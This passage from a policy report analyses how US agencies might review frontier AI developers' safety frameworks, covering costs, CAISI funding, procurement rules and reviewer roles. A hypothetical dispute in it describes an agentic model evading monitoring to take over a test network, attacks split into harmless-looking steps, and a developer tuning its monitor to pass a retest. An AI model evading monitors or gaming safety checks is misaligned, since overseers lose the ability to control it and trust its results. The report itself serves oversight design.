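Most of the good reasons for secrecy apply to details such as attack methods, network layouts and safeguard weaknesses. They rarely justify hiding which versions of the model and framework the reviewer examined, what standard it applied, what it couldn't see or what it concluded. But if the reviewer finds a serious flaw in a model that people are already using, attackers might learn where to look even from a failing verdict, so a short delay in publishing the verdict while the developer fixes the flaw would be reasonable.

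When details stay secret, random rechecks by a second reviewer with the same access as the first can partly replace outside scrutiny. If the evidence is classified, the agency should ask for an unclassified summary of the result and the reasons for it before making an award. The contracting officer could put that summary in the file and, if the decision went against a bidder, share it so the company can respond to the specific reasons.

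## What each option costs and who pays

The costs of a review can include specialists, computing for tests, secure rooms, cleared staff and random rechecks. The developer's employees also spend time answering questions, and the agency may wait longer for a product it needs. Federal contracts don't yet require framework reviews, so the available figures are budgets, proposals and fees for other kinds of assessment.

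### Staff, computing and secure facilities

Staff are usually the largest running cost. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated CAISI's needs in May 2026 and assumed a salary of $195,200 per specialist, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. Benefits and other operating costs bring the total to about $350,000 a year for each specialist. Senior researchers would cost more because CAISI competes with AI companies for them.

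The Institute budgeted computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overhead, or about $5.7 million of the $84 million a year it thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need. Thorough reviews could raise that share, because giving a model more attempts and better tools uses more computing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to establish and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

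Using laboratories that already have secure sites would be cheaper. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for a sponsoring agency. It suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million for each later year. The proposal describes this range as a starting point, and it covers only tests against the government's classified cyber benchmarks. Reading frameworks and auditing compliance would cost extra.

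METR's test of one Anthropic monitoring system is a useful reference for staff time on a real frontier review. It took one employee three weeks, which costs about $20,000 at $350,000 a year. A review of a whole framework would take many times as long.

### What cybersecurity assessments cost

The Defense Department has broken down the estimated cost of an outside assessment under its CMMC program. Petronella Technology Group, a compliance vendor, reports the estimates for a three-year Level 2 certificate.

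| | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment firm's fee | $31,234 (120 hours) | $52,056 (200 hours) |
| Company's own costs | $73,436 | $65,712 |
| Total over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

Market prices can be higher. Elevate Consult, another vendor, estimates that the assessment firm generally charges $30,000 to $75,000, but $120,000 to $150,000 or more for companies with over 500 employees.

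The company's own costs are larger than the official fee in both columns, mostly because its staff have to prepare for the assessment and help the assessors. If framework reviews followed the same pattern, a developer would spend $1.30 to $2.40 on its own staff for every dollar it paid the assessor. The pattern may not hold, but if it does, an official who asks only about the fee would miss more than half the cost.

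The department also excludes the cost of putting the security controls in place from its official totals because, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), contractors already had to have them. The cost of AI safeguards should likewise be kept separate from the cost of reviewing them. The computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring probably costs far more than any review, but OpenAI adopted the monitoring without a contract that required a review.

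The department estimates that a self-assessment costs a larger company $40,691 every three years, according to Greenberg Traurig. An outside assessment therefore costs about $77,000 more, or $26,000 more a year.

FedRAMP costs are harder to estimate. GAO reported in 2024 that estimates from agencies and cloud providers ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, and it recommended that the White House budget office tell agencies how to track these costs consistently. A government that starts framework reviews should set rules for tracking costs before the first review.

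### Is CAISI's budget $10 million or $15 million?

CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year is reported as either $10 million or $15 million, and both figures are right because they count different money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and ABC News reported the same figure in November. The Institute for Progress reached $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, uses the Institute's figure. The loan period ended with the 2026 fiscal year on 30 September, so $10 million is the safer figure for current planning.

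The same difference explains why two comparisons with the UK's AI Security Institute give different ratios. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer wrote that the UK institute had almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies just under $90 million if Transformer used the $15 million figure for CAISI.

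CAISI's budget for the fiscal year that began in October is unsettled. The President requested $27 million, but made the request before Claude Mythos was released. The government's stopgap funding expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

The House Science Committee's bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI through 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Sexton wants at least $100 million, the amount in the draft Great American AI Act. If either bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

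### Twelve reviews a year

If six developers each need two reviews a year, the minimum frequency for adequacy reviews under the FRONTIER Act, there would be 12 reviews a year. The table divides each yearly sum by 12, assuming the money pays only for these reviews.

| Source of the figure | Yearly sum | Available per review |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 appropriation | $10 million | $0.83 million |
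| House Science Committee bill | $20 million | $1.7 million |
| President's 2027 request | $27 million | $2.3 million |
| FFRDC proposal, first year | $30–75 million | $2.5–6.3 million |
| FFRDC proposal, later years | $20–50 million | $1.7–4.2 million |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | $7 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | $8.3 million |

These are sums available, not measured costs. A good review might cost less than $0.83 million or more than $8.3 million.

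If CAISI spent none of its $10 million on computing, it could pay for about 28 specialists at $350,000 each, or nearly five per developer all year. That might be enough for a respectable review. But CAISI also tests Chinese models, writes guidance and helps GSA with its testing platform. If half its budget went to reviews, each developer would get two or three people, too few to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the company's records. At the same rate, the later-year FFRDC range would pay for roughly ten to 24 people per developer.

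If ten agencies each reviewed all six developers twice a year, they would carry out 120 reviews, 108 of which would duplicate another agency's work. At $0.83 million each, the reviews would cost $100 million a year, including $90 million for the duplicates. At the later-year FFRDC rates, the duplicates alone would cost $180 million to $450 million. The agencies would also need about 290 specialists, and a shortage of qualified people would probably limit the number of reviews sooner than the budget would.

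Some of the repeated work would be useful, because each agency has to check how the safeguards operate in its own systems. If that check took a tenth of a full review and the agencies shared the rest, they would do the equivalent of about 23 full reviews instead of 120. At $0.83 million each, the 23 reviews would cost $19 million. The tenth is a guess, but sharing would still save most of the money if the agency-specific part were twice as large.

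### Who pays in the end?

The organization that receives the bill may be able to pass it on.

| Cost | When the government reviews | When the developer hires an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, computing and facilities | Taxpayers, unless the government can charge fees | The developer |
| The developer's staff time | The developer | The developer |
| Delay to an award | The agency, which waits for the product, and the developer, which waits for payment | The same |
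| Checking the reviewers' work | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, or developers through fees or extra assessments |

A developer that pays for a private review can raise its prices to recover the cost, so the government may still end up paying. Suppose reviews cost a developer $5 million a year and federal agencies account for 2% of its sales. If it recovers the cost by raising all its prices by the same percentage, the agencies pay $100,000. If it raises only its federal prices, they pay the full $5 million. Competition would limit such increases, but less so when every competitor has to pay for a similar review.

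Congress could instead charge developers directly. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the June discussion draft, would let CAISI collect fees from licensed assessors and large developers. The fees could cover the center's costs under the act but not exceed them. CAISI could spend the money without waiting for a new appropriation, so a budget dispute in Congress would be less likely to interrupt reviews.

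The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would charge large developers a narrower fee, only enough to run a public register of their names and owners. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists no funding for the new Under Secretary, whose office might therefore depend on whatever money the Commerce Department could spare.

Supervising the assessors well could be expensive. Rechecking work equal to a fifth of the 12 reviews would cost $2 million to $10 million a year, at $0.83 million to $4.2 million per review. The higher total would use up CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation. Ordering developers to obtain extra assessments would presumably shift some of this cost to them.

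Buying agencies could also pay CAISI to review the frameworks without a new law. The Institute for Progress points out that they could buy evaluations under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy services from another. Ten agencies could fund a $10 million review program for $1 million each. The Institute regards such purchases as a stopgap, and CAISI would have trouble hiring permanent staff with funding that might not be renewed the next year.

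### Would reviews shut out small firms?

Small defense contractors have had this problem with CMMC, and in July the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments that were due to become routine in November. The department cited prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). Self-assessments and the underlying security requirements stayed in force (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*).

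The department then asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), and critics complained that the program hurt smaller businesses most. Companies that dislike a rule have more reason to respond than others, so we can't infer from these responses how many firms would have left. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

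The cost estimates make the complaint believable. A small company would pay 89% as much as a larger one for the same certificate. A small company with $1 million in annual revenue would spend about 3.5% of it on certification each year, before paying for the controls themselves.

A framework review would also have a high fixed cost, because judging a small developer's bioweapons threshold takes about as much expertise as judging a large one's. But the main proposals would cover only companies with a lot of money. The table shows what reviews would cost the smallest developer that each proposal covers. The costs are based on two reviews a year, except for the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit.

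| Proposal | Smallest developer covered | At $0.83 million per review | At $4.2 million per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy | $10 billion in AI spending over three years | 0.05% of yearly AI spending | 0.25% |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance | $1 billion in AI spending over three years | 0.25% of yearly AI spending | 1.25% |
| Great American AI Act draft | $500 million in yearly revenue | 0.3% of revenue | 1.7% |
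| ARI's plan | $100 million in yearly computing for frontier training | 1.7% of that computing cost | 8.3% |

The FRONTIER Act would therefore hardly burden the companies it covers. The compliance audit might be a greater burden for a young developer with little revenue. At the act's revenue minimum of $50 million over three years, one audit a year would cost 5% to 25% of revenue. But that company would also be spending over $300 million a year on AI, so its investors could presumably afford the audit. ARI's lower threshold could be a real burden if reviews proved expensive.

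A supporter quoted in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* argued that these thresholds would let smaller innovators build technology instead of navigating red tape. That describes the bill fairly, but a federal contract could undo the protection. If a solicitation required every bidder to supply an assessor's report, a developer too small for the act to cover would still have to buy one. Two reviews at $0.83 million each would cost a company with $10 million in revenue 17% of that revenue.

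An agency could avoid this by applying the requirement only above the act's thresholds. But a small developer with a dangerous model would then escape review, and the Under Secretary could not fix this by regulation, because the bill allows that office to raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a small developer's model might be dangerous, it would be better for the government to pay for the review than to exempt the developer or exclude it.

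Resellers and companies that build on someone else's model also need protection from review costs. A small reseller shouldn't have to commission a review of the developer's framework. If the government reviews the framework once, every reseller can cite that review. Companies that build on free, downloadable models would have a harder time, since the model's developer may have no interest in federal business and no reason to cooperate.

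### Would developers stop selling to the government?

Two reviews a year would cost a developer $1.7 million to $8.3 million at the rates used above, plus its own staff time. A developer earning a 20% profit on federal sales would need $8 million to $42 million in those sales each year to cover the reviews.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer their chatbots to federal agencies through GSA for $1 per agency for a year. No developer could recover the cost of a review at that price. But both companies were presumably already accepting a loss to win users and later contracts, so the added cost of a review might not have deterred them from making the offer.

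Defense work can be worth much more. In July 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reviews would cost 1% to 4% of that sum if a developer received all of it in one year. But $200 million is the maximum, and a developer that received only a tenth of it might find the reviews hard to justify on federal sales alone.

Developers seem likely to accept the fee. Six of them signed the White House accord even though no contract depended on it, and Anthropic's break with the Pentagon was not about the cost of compliance.

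Delay could matter more to a developer than the review fee. On a contract worth $20 million a year, a four-week wait postpones about $1.5 million in payments, nearly as much as two reviews at the lowest rate. A developer may also worry that failing a federal review would put off its commercial customers, whose business is worth far more than the government's.

The agency can lower the cost by accepting work that a developer has already paid for. If an auditor hired under the White House accord has tested the developer's monitoring, the federal reviewer could recheck a sample of those tests and spend the rest of its time on the thresholds. Companies that did not sign the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon, might have less existing work to offer and face a larger bill.

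## Dividing the review among several bodies

An agency can rely on an auditor's tests or a laboratory's analysis, but it can't let either decide who gets a federal contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) bars agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental functions", which include awarding and terminating contracts.

### What outsiders may and may not decide

The regulation gives examples of work that officials must do themselves and work that contractors may generally do. The examples below are the most relevant to a framework review.

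| Stage | Only an official may | A contractor may |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the requirement | Approve the requirements and evaluation criteria | Help draft the statement of work |
| Comparing offers | Vote on the board that selects the winner | Evaluate proposals technically and advise that board |
| Checking performance | Accept or reject the product, and act on performance evaluations | Inspect the product and evaluate another contractor's performance |
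| Award and termination | Award or end the contract | Give officials legal advice |
| Policy | Determine agency policy and how regulations apply | Analyze the options |

There is good reason to keep adequacy decisions with officials, because a firm that decides how low a bioweapons threshold must be for every federal purchase is probably making policy. Checking whether a developer has moved its model weights is only an inspection.

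Work that an outside assessor is allowed to do can still become a function reserved for government if officials stop using their own judgment. The Congressional Research Service (2011) described a policy letter with two tests for such functions, one based on the nature of the function and the other on the discretion involved. If an official approves every framework that an assessor passes, and lacks the time or knowledge to disagree, the assessor is in effect making the decision.

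Before hiring outside reviewers, the agency must give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. If the reviewers will evaluate bidders' proposals, the agency must also establish that neither it nor another federal agency has enough qualified staff. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text, shows this staffing requirement in both. An agency should therefore ask CAISI for help before it pays a private specialist to evaluate bidders' frameworks.

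The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) applies these limits to the government's own contracts for services. They don't directly cover an assessor the developer hires, even if the agency relies heavily on that assessor's verdict. The officer still has to make the award, but the rule doesn't ensure that the officer reads the assessor's report first.

In June, the council that writes the regulation proposed moving the rule from Part 7 to Part 37, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The proposal had no effective date.

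### An assessor reports and an official decides

A framework review modeled on FedRAMP, the cloud security program, would have five steps:

1. The developer hires an accredited assessor.
2. The assessor examines the developer and reports what it found and what it couldn't check.
3. A central office, probably at GSA, checks the quality of the report and asks for missing evidence.
4. An official at the buying agency reads the report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
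5. The developer sends regular updates, and the agency reconsiders its decision if they reveal a serious problem.

Under rules revised in June 2026, FedRAMP grades cloud services in four classes, including a transitional one for providers that plan to earn a higher certification later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A similar class could suit a developer whose first framework review is unfinished, as long as the transitional status had an end date and agencies did not use the model for sensitive work.

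The danger in this design is that the official signs off on whatever the assessor reports. FedRAMP's rules (2026) require an agency to notify the program if an update raises concerns that would probably lead the agency to withdraw its approval. But the rules only recommend that agencies review each update, and an official who doesn't read the updates will have no concerns to report.

Even a skeptical central office may not be enough. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found that FedRAMP had authorized GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. The government's own evaluators had judged it unfavorably in late 2024. Two assessors had recommended it even though they could not check everything, ProPublica reported. A GSA spokesperson said the program now has stronger oversight. GCC High is only one case, but it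 shows that the government can approve a product its own experts doubt.

A framework review should therefore require the deciding official to answer each serious doubt in writing. The official could still accept the risk but would have to explain why, and a later reviewer could check whether the reason was sound.

### A federally funded laboratory assesses and an agency decides

The Federation of American Scientists memo on Executive Order 14409 would have four FFRDCs, which work mainly for a sponsoring agency, test frontier models. It is concerned that the NSA helps set the classified cyber benchmark and its director also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The memo proposes this sequence:

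1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the benchmark, as the order already requires.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Pentagon assigns the work to an FFRDC, and the developer gives that center direct access.
3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps the full logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report, which finds for each standard that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined".
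5. The NSA's director uses the report to make the final decision.

The "undetermined" result would also be useful in framework reviews, because a reviewer who has to choose between pass and fail may hide real uncertainty. A civilian agency could adapt the sequence by asking an FFRDC to test a contractor's model and inspect its security, then having a federal official decide whether the framework was adequate.

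The memo estimates that the program would need 38 to 58 staff years annually, including 20 to 30 for running 15 to 30 evaluations. That would be a small addition for MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, which provided 2,042 staff years of technical work for the Pentagon in fiscal year 2021, according to GAO's *Defense Research Centers*. But it would equal 19% to 29% of the 203 staff years that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute provided. The Institute has relevant experience from helping the Pentagon develop the CMMC program, but it would have to hire staff or drop other work.

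The main advantage of FFRDCs over private assessors is that they don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on their sponsors. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires them to be objective and free of organizational conflicts of interest, but defines the sponsor as the agency that manages, monitors and funds them. GAO notes that the sponsor also reviews each center at least every five years.

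One of the four centers in the memo, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, has an especially close tie to the NSA, which GAO lists as its primary sponsor. If that center tested a model, it would apply a benchmark the NSA had helped write, and the NSA's director would make the decision. The other three centers each have a Pentagon office as their primary sponsor, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The memo concedes that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" but argues that they would still improve on the present arrangement. That is probably right for catching technical errors, but it is less convincing for a politically charged case, such as a review of Anthropic during its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

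Long contracts may give these centers some protection, so that a single unwelcome finding doesn't put their future at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) mentions an Energy Department laboratory that has worked under the same contract since 1964. But members of Congress have questioned how well agencies oversee FFRDCs and why so many contracts are awarded without competition.

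A buyer can reduce the conflict by choosing a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that a different department sponsors. In 2021, 12 agencies sponsored 42 FFRDCs, and the Energy Department had the most, with 16. An FFRDC may work for agencies other than its sponsor, but only when the work isn't available from the private sector. If a good market for private assessors developed, agencies might therefore lose this option for some of the work.

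### The government examines first and private assessors join later

Under ARI's plan, private assessors could join the government's examiners in a risk area only after an official such as the Commerce Secretary certified, against fixed criteria, that the area had enough accredited assessors. Cybersecurity might qualify years before loss of control, because many more firms already test computer security.

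The table shows the workload if six developers each had one round of compliance examinations in all five of ARI's risk areas, with every area in the same phase.

| Phase | Who examines each developer in each risk area | Government examinations | Private examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The government | 30 | 0 |
| Two | The government and an assessor the developer chooses | 30 | 30 |
| Three | An assessor the developer chooses and another the government assigns | A share that ARI doesn't specify | Up to 60 |

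The government would judge adequacy, resolve disagreements, and inspect the assessors' work in every phase. ARI also wants a permanent team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, to examine each developer's safety practices.

ARI would bring in private assessors because it expects the government to run short of examiners' time before it runs short of expertise. But in phase two, officials would still do all 30 examinations and would also have to supervise the private assessors. Officials would get relief only in phase three, and ARI acknowledges that the market might never become strong enough to reach that phase.

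ARI designed its plan to work without a private market, so reviews would continue if the market stalled. But the government would then have a permanent and possibly growing workload, and an underfunded office might do shallower examinations or reduce its work by certifying an area too early. To guard against early certification, the government could require candidate assessors to repeat several of its past examinations without seeing the results. If they missed problems that federal examiners had found, the area wouldn't be ready.

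The full plan needs a statute, but agencies could follow the same sequence in their contracts. They could rely on federal reviewers at first, then accept a private report alongside the federal one, and stop duplicating the work only after federal and private reviewers had agreed on serious problems several times.

### Who should do each task

An agency can combine these designs, because the four review tasks require different skills and different amounts of judgment. The following division would give each body the work it does best.

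| Task | Who does it | Reason | If CAISI lacks staff | If no assessor is accredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A GSA policy analyst, once for each version of the framework | The work is careful reading, and every agency can use the result | No change | No change |
| Adequacy | CAISI's specialists advise, and a named GSA official decides | An accountable official should decide how much risk is acceptable | An FFRDC advises, and the GSA official still decides | No change |
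| Compliance | An accredited assessor, with random federal rechecks | The work is long and needs auditors, but much of it has a fixed text to check against | An FFRDC does the rechecks | A joint team of auditors and technical specialists, whose credentials CAISI has checked |
| Model testing | CAISI | It has agreements with developers and experience of testing their models | An FFRDC with secure computers, starting with the risks most relevant to the purchase | No change |

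The buying agency would still check that the safeguards work in its own systems, and its contracting officer would award the contract. If the assessor found that compliance depended on a vague phrase in the framework, the GSA official would decide what the phrase means and apply that meaning to every developer.

The drawback of giving GSA the adequacy decision is that GSA also runs the program that speeds up federal AI purchases. The deciding official should therefore work outside that program and have no sales or adoption targets. CAISI's advice should go into the record unedited.

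These arrangements would take time to set up because CAISI and GSA would need a written agreement on staff time, and an FFRDC would need a task order and access to the developer. If CAISI is short of staff and no FFRDC is available, the agency would do better to buy the model for a short period, keep it out of sensitive systems and record which review tasks remain undone. It shouldn't treat the developer's own assessment as a substitute for those tasks.

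### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose the developer in the coding example has turned on the monitoring it promised for sessions in which the model works as an agent. An accredited assessor runs 200 attacks, the monitoring stops 198, and the assessor passes the safeguards. CAISI then runs 20 attacks of its own. The monitoring fails to stop six, and in each of those the model takes over the test network. The agency has 30 days to decide whether to extend the developer's contract.

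#### Days 1 to 7: limit the risk and compare the evidence

The agency should limit its use of the model on the first day, before anyone knows which reviewer is right. If the contract includes GSA's AI clause, the agency can suspend use at any time. It may not need to suspend all use, because the attacks depend on the model's ability to run commands. The agency could switch off that feature and still let staff ask the model to write or explain code.

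These limits would protect only the agency's systems. Other customers would still be exposed, so CAISI should tell the developer about the weakness immediately. ARI would go further and halt development or deployment during such a dispute, but a contracting officer has no power to order that.

The two results may not conflict. CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards, which measures capability well but can't show that the normal safeguards failed. The reviewers may also have tested different versions. Or the assessor may have used openly malicious requests, while CAISI divided its attack into steps that looked harmless. That difference affected the results in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2.

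Each team should give the other its logs and repeat a few of the other's attacks on the version the agency uses. If CAISI's attack works again, it should count for more than the 198 that failed, because it shows that the monitoring misses at least one kind of attack even though it stops others. The agency should still ask whether a real attacker would have the access, time and computing power that CAISI's testers had.

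#### Days 3 to 24: let the developer reply and test any fix

The developer should receive enough of CAISI's logs to reproduce the attack, and ten working days to respond. The developer might show that CAISI used the wrong settings, argue that the attack is unrealistic, or accept the finding and change the monitoring.

CAISI should test any fix with new versions of the attack as well as the original. Otherwise, the developer might pass by setting up its monitoring to recognize the six sessions CAISI already reported. If CAISI can't finish the retest in time, the agency should treat the fix as unproven.

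#### Days 25 to 30: decide

The contracting officer can now match the decision to the evidence.

| What the agency knows | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|
| CAISI tested the wrong version or settings, and the agency's version stops the attack | Extend the contract and lift the limits |
| The attack works, but a fix stops both the original and the new versions | Extend the contract and require another test within a few months |
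| The attack works, and the fix fails or remains unproven | Extend briefly with the agent features off, if the contract allows it and the agency needs the product |
| The developer refuses to provide the logs or model version needed to settle the question | Let the contract end |

The officer has to make this decision personally, and citing a fail from CAISI or a pass from the assessor is not enough to justify it. The file should explain which evidence the officer relied on, how the developer replied and why any remaining risk is acceptable.

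To keep its right to extend the contract, the agency must also give the vendor preliminary notice under a common federal option clause, usually 60 days before the contract ends. That notice doesn't commit the agency to extending, so the officer can send it before the review is finished.

#### After the decision: appeal and follow-up

A developer usually has little chance of overturning an agency's decision not to extend a contract, because the government has no duty to exercise an option. The developer would generally have to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion. If the agency instead terminated the contract for cause, the developer could appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.

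Neither route is a good way to settle a technical question quickly. The agency could also offer a short internal appeal, in which an official not involved in the purchase asks an FFRDC to examine the disputed tests. The limits on use should stay in place during the appeal, because the developer can recover from a delay more easily than the agency can from a break-in.

GSA should send the result to every agency that uses the model. Someone also needs to find out why the assessor missed the attack. Under ARI's plan, the assessor could lose its accreditation if it acted in bad faith, but an honest assessor that used an outdated set of attacks needs better methods. Federal reviewers should also recheck the assessor's other recent reports for the same gap.

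### Signs that a review has become a formality

Every step in these designs can take place on schedule without anyone examining the developer seriously. An official who supervises the reviews, or inherits them from someone else, should look for these signs:

- **The official's decision copies the assessor's conclusion.** It contains no questions, disagreements or reasons of its own, and the official may have signed it on the day the report arrived.
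- **Nobody opened the evidence.** The access log shows that the assessor never viewed documents it cites, or that the agency read only the summary.
- **The important parts are in the list of exclusions.** The assessor couldn't examine the monitoring or the security of the weights, but recommended approval anyway.
- **The report describes a different product.** It covers an earlier model, an old version of the framework or settings that the agency doesn't use.
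- **The same problem returns every year.** The developer promises to fix it, the agency accepts the promise, and nobody checks.
- **The second reviewer never disagrees.** This is especially worrying if the second team sees the first team's conclusions before starting its own work.
- **A negative finding has no effect.** The agency keeps extending "temporary" approvals because its staff now depend on the product.

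A long run of passes is harder to interpret, since developers may be keeping their promises. The supervising official can test the reviewers by giving them a practice file with a few planted errors, such as test results from the wrong model version or a safeguard with no evidence behind it. If the reviewers approve the practice file, their real approvals deserve rechecking.
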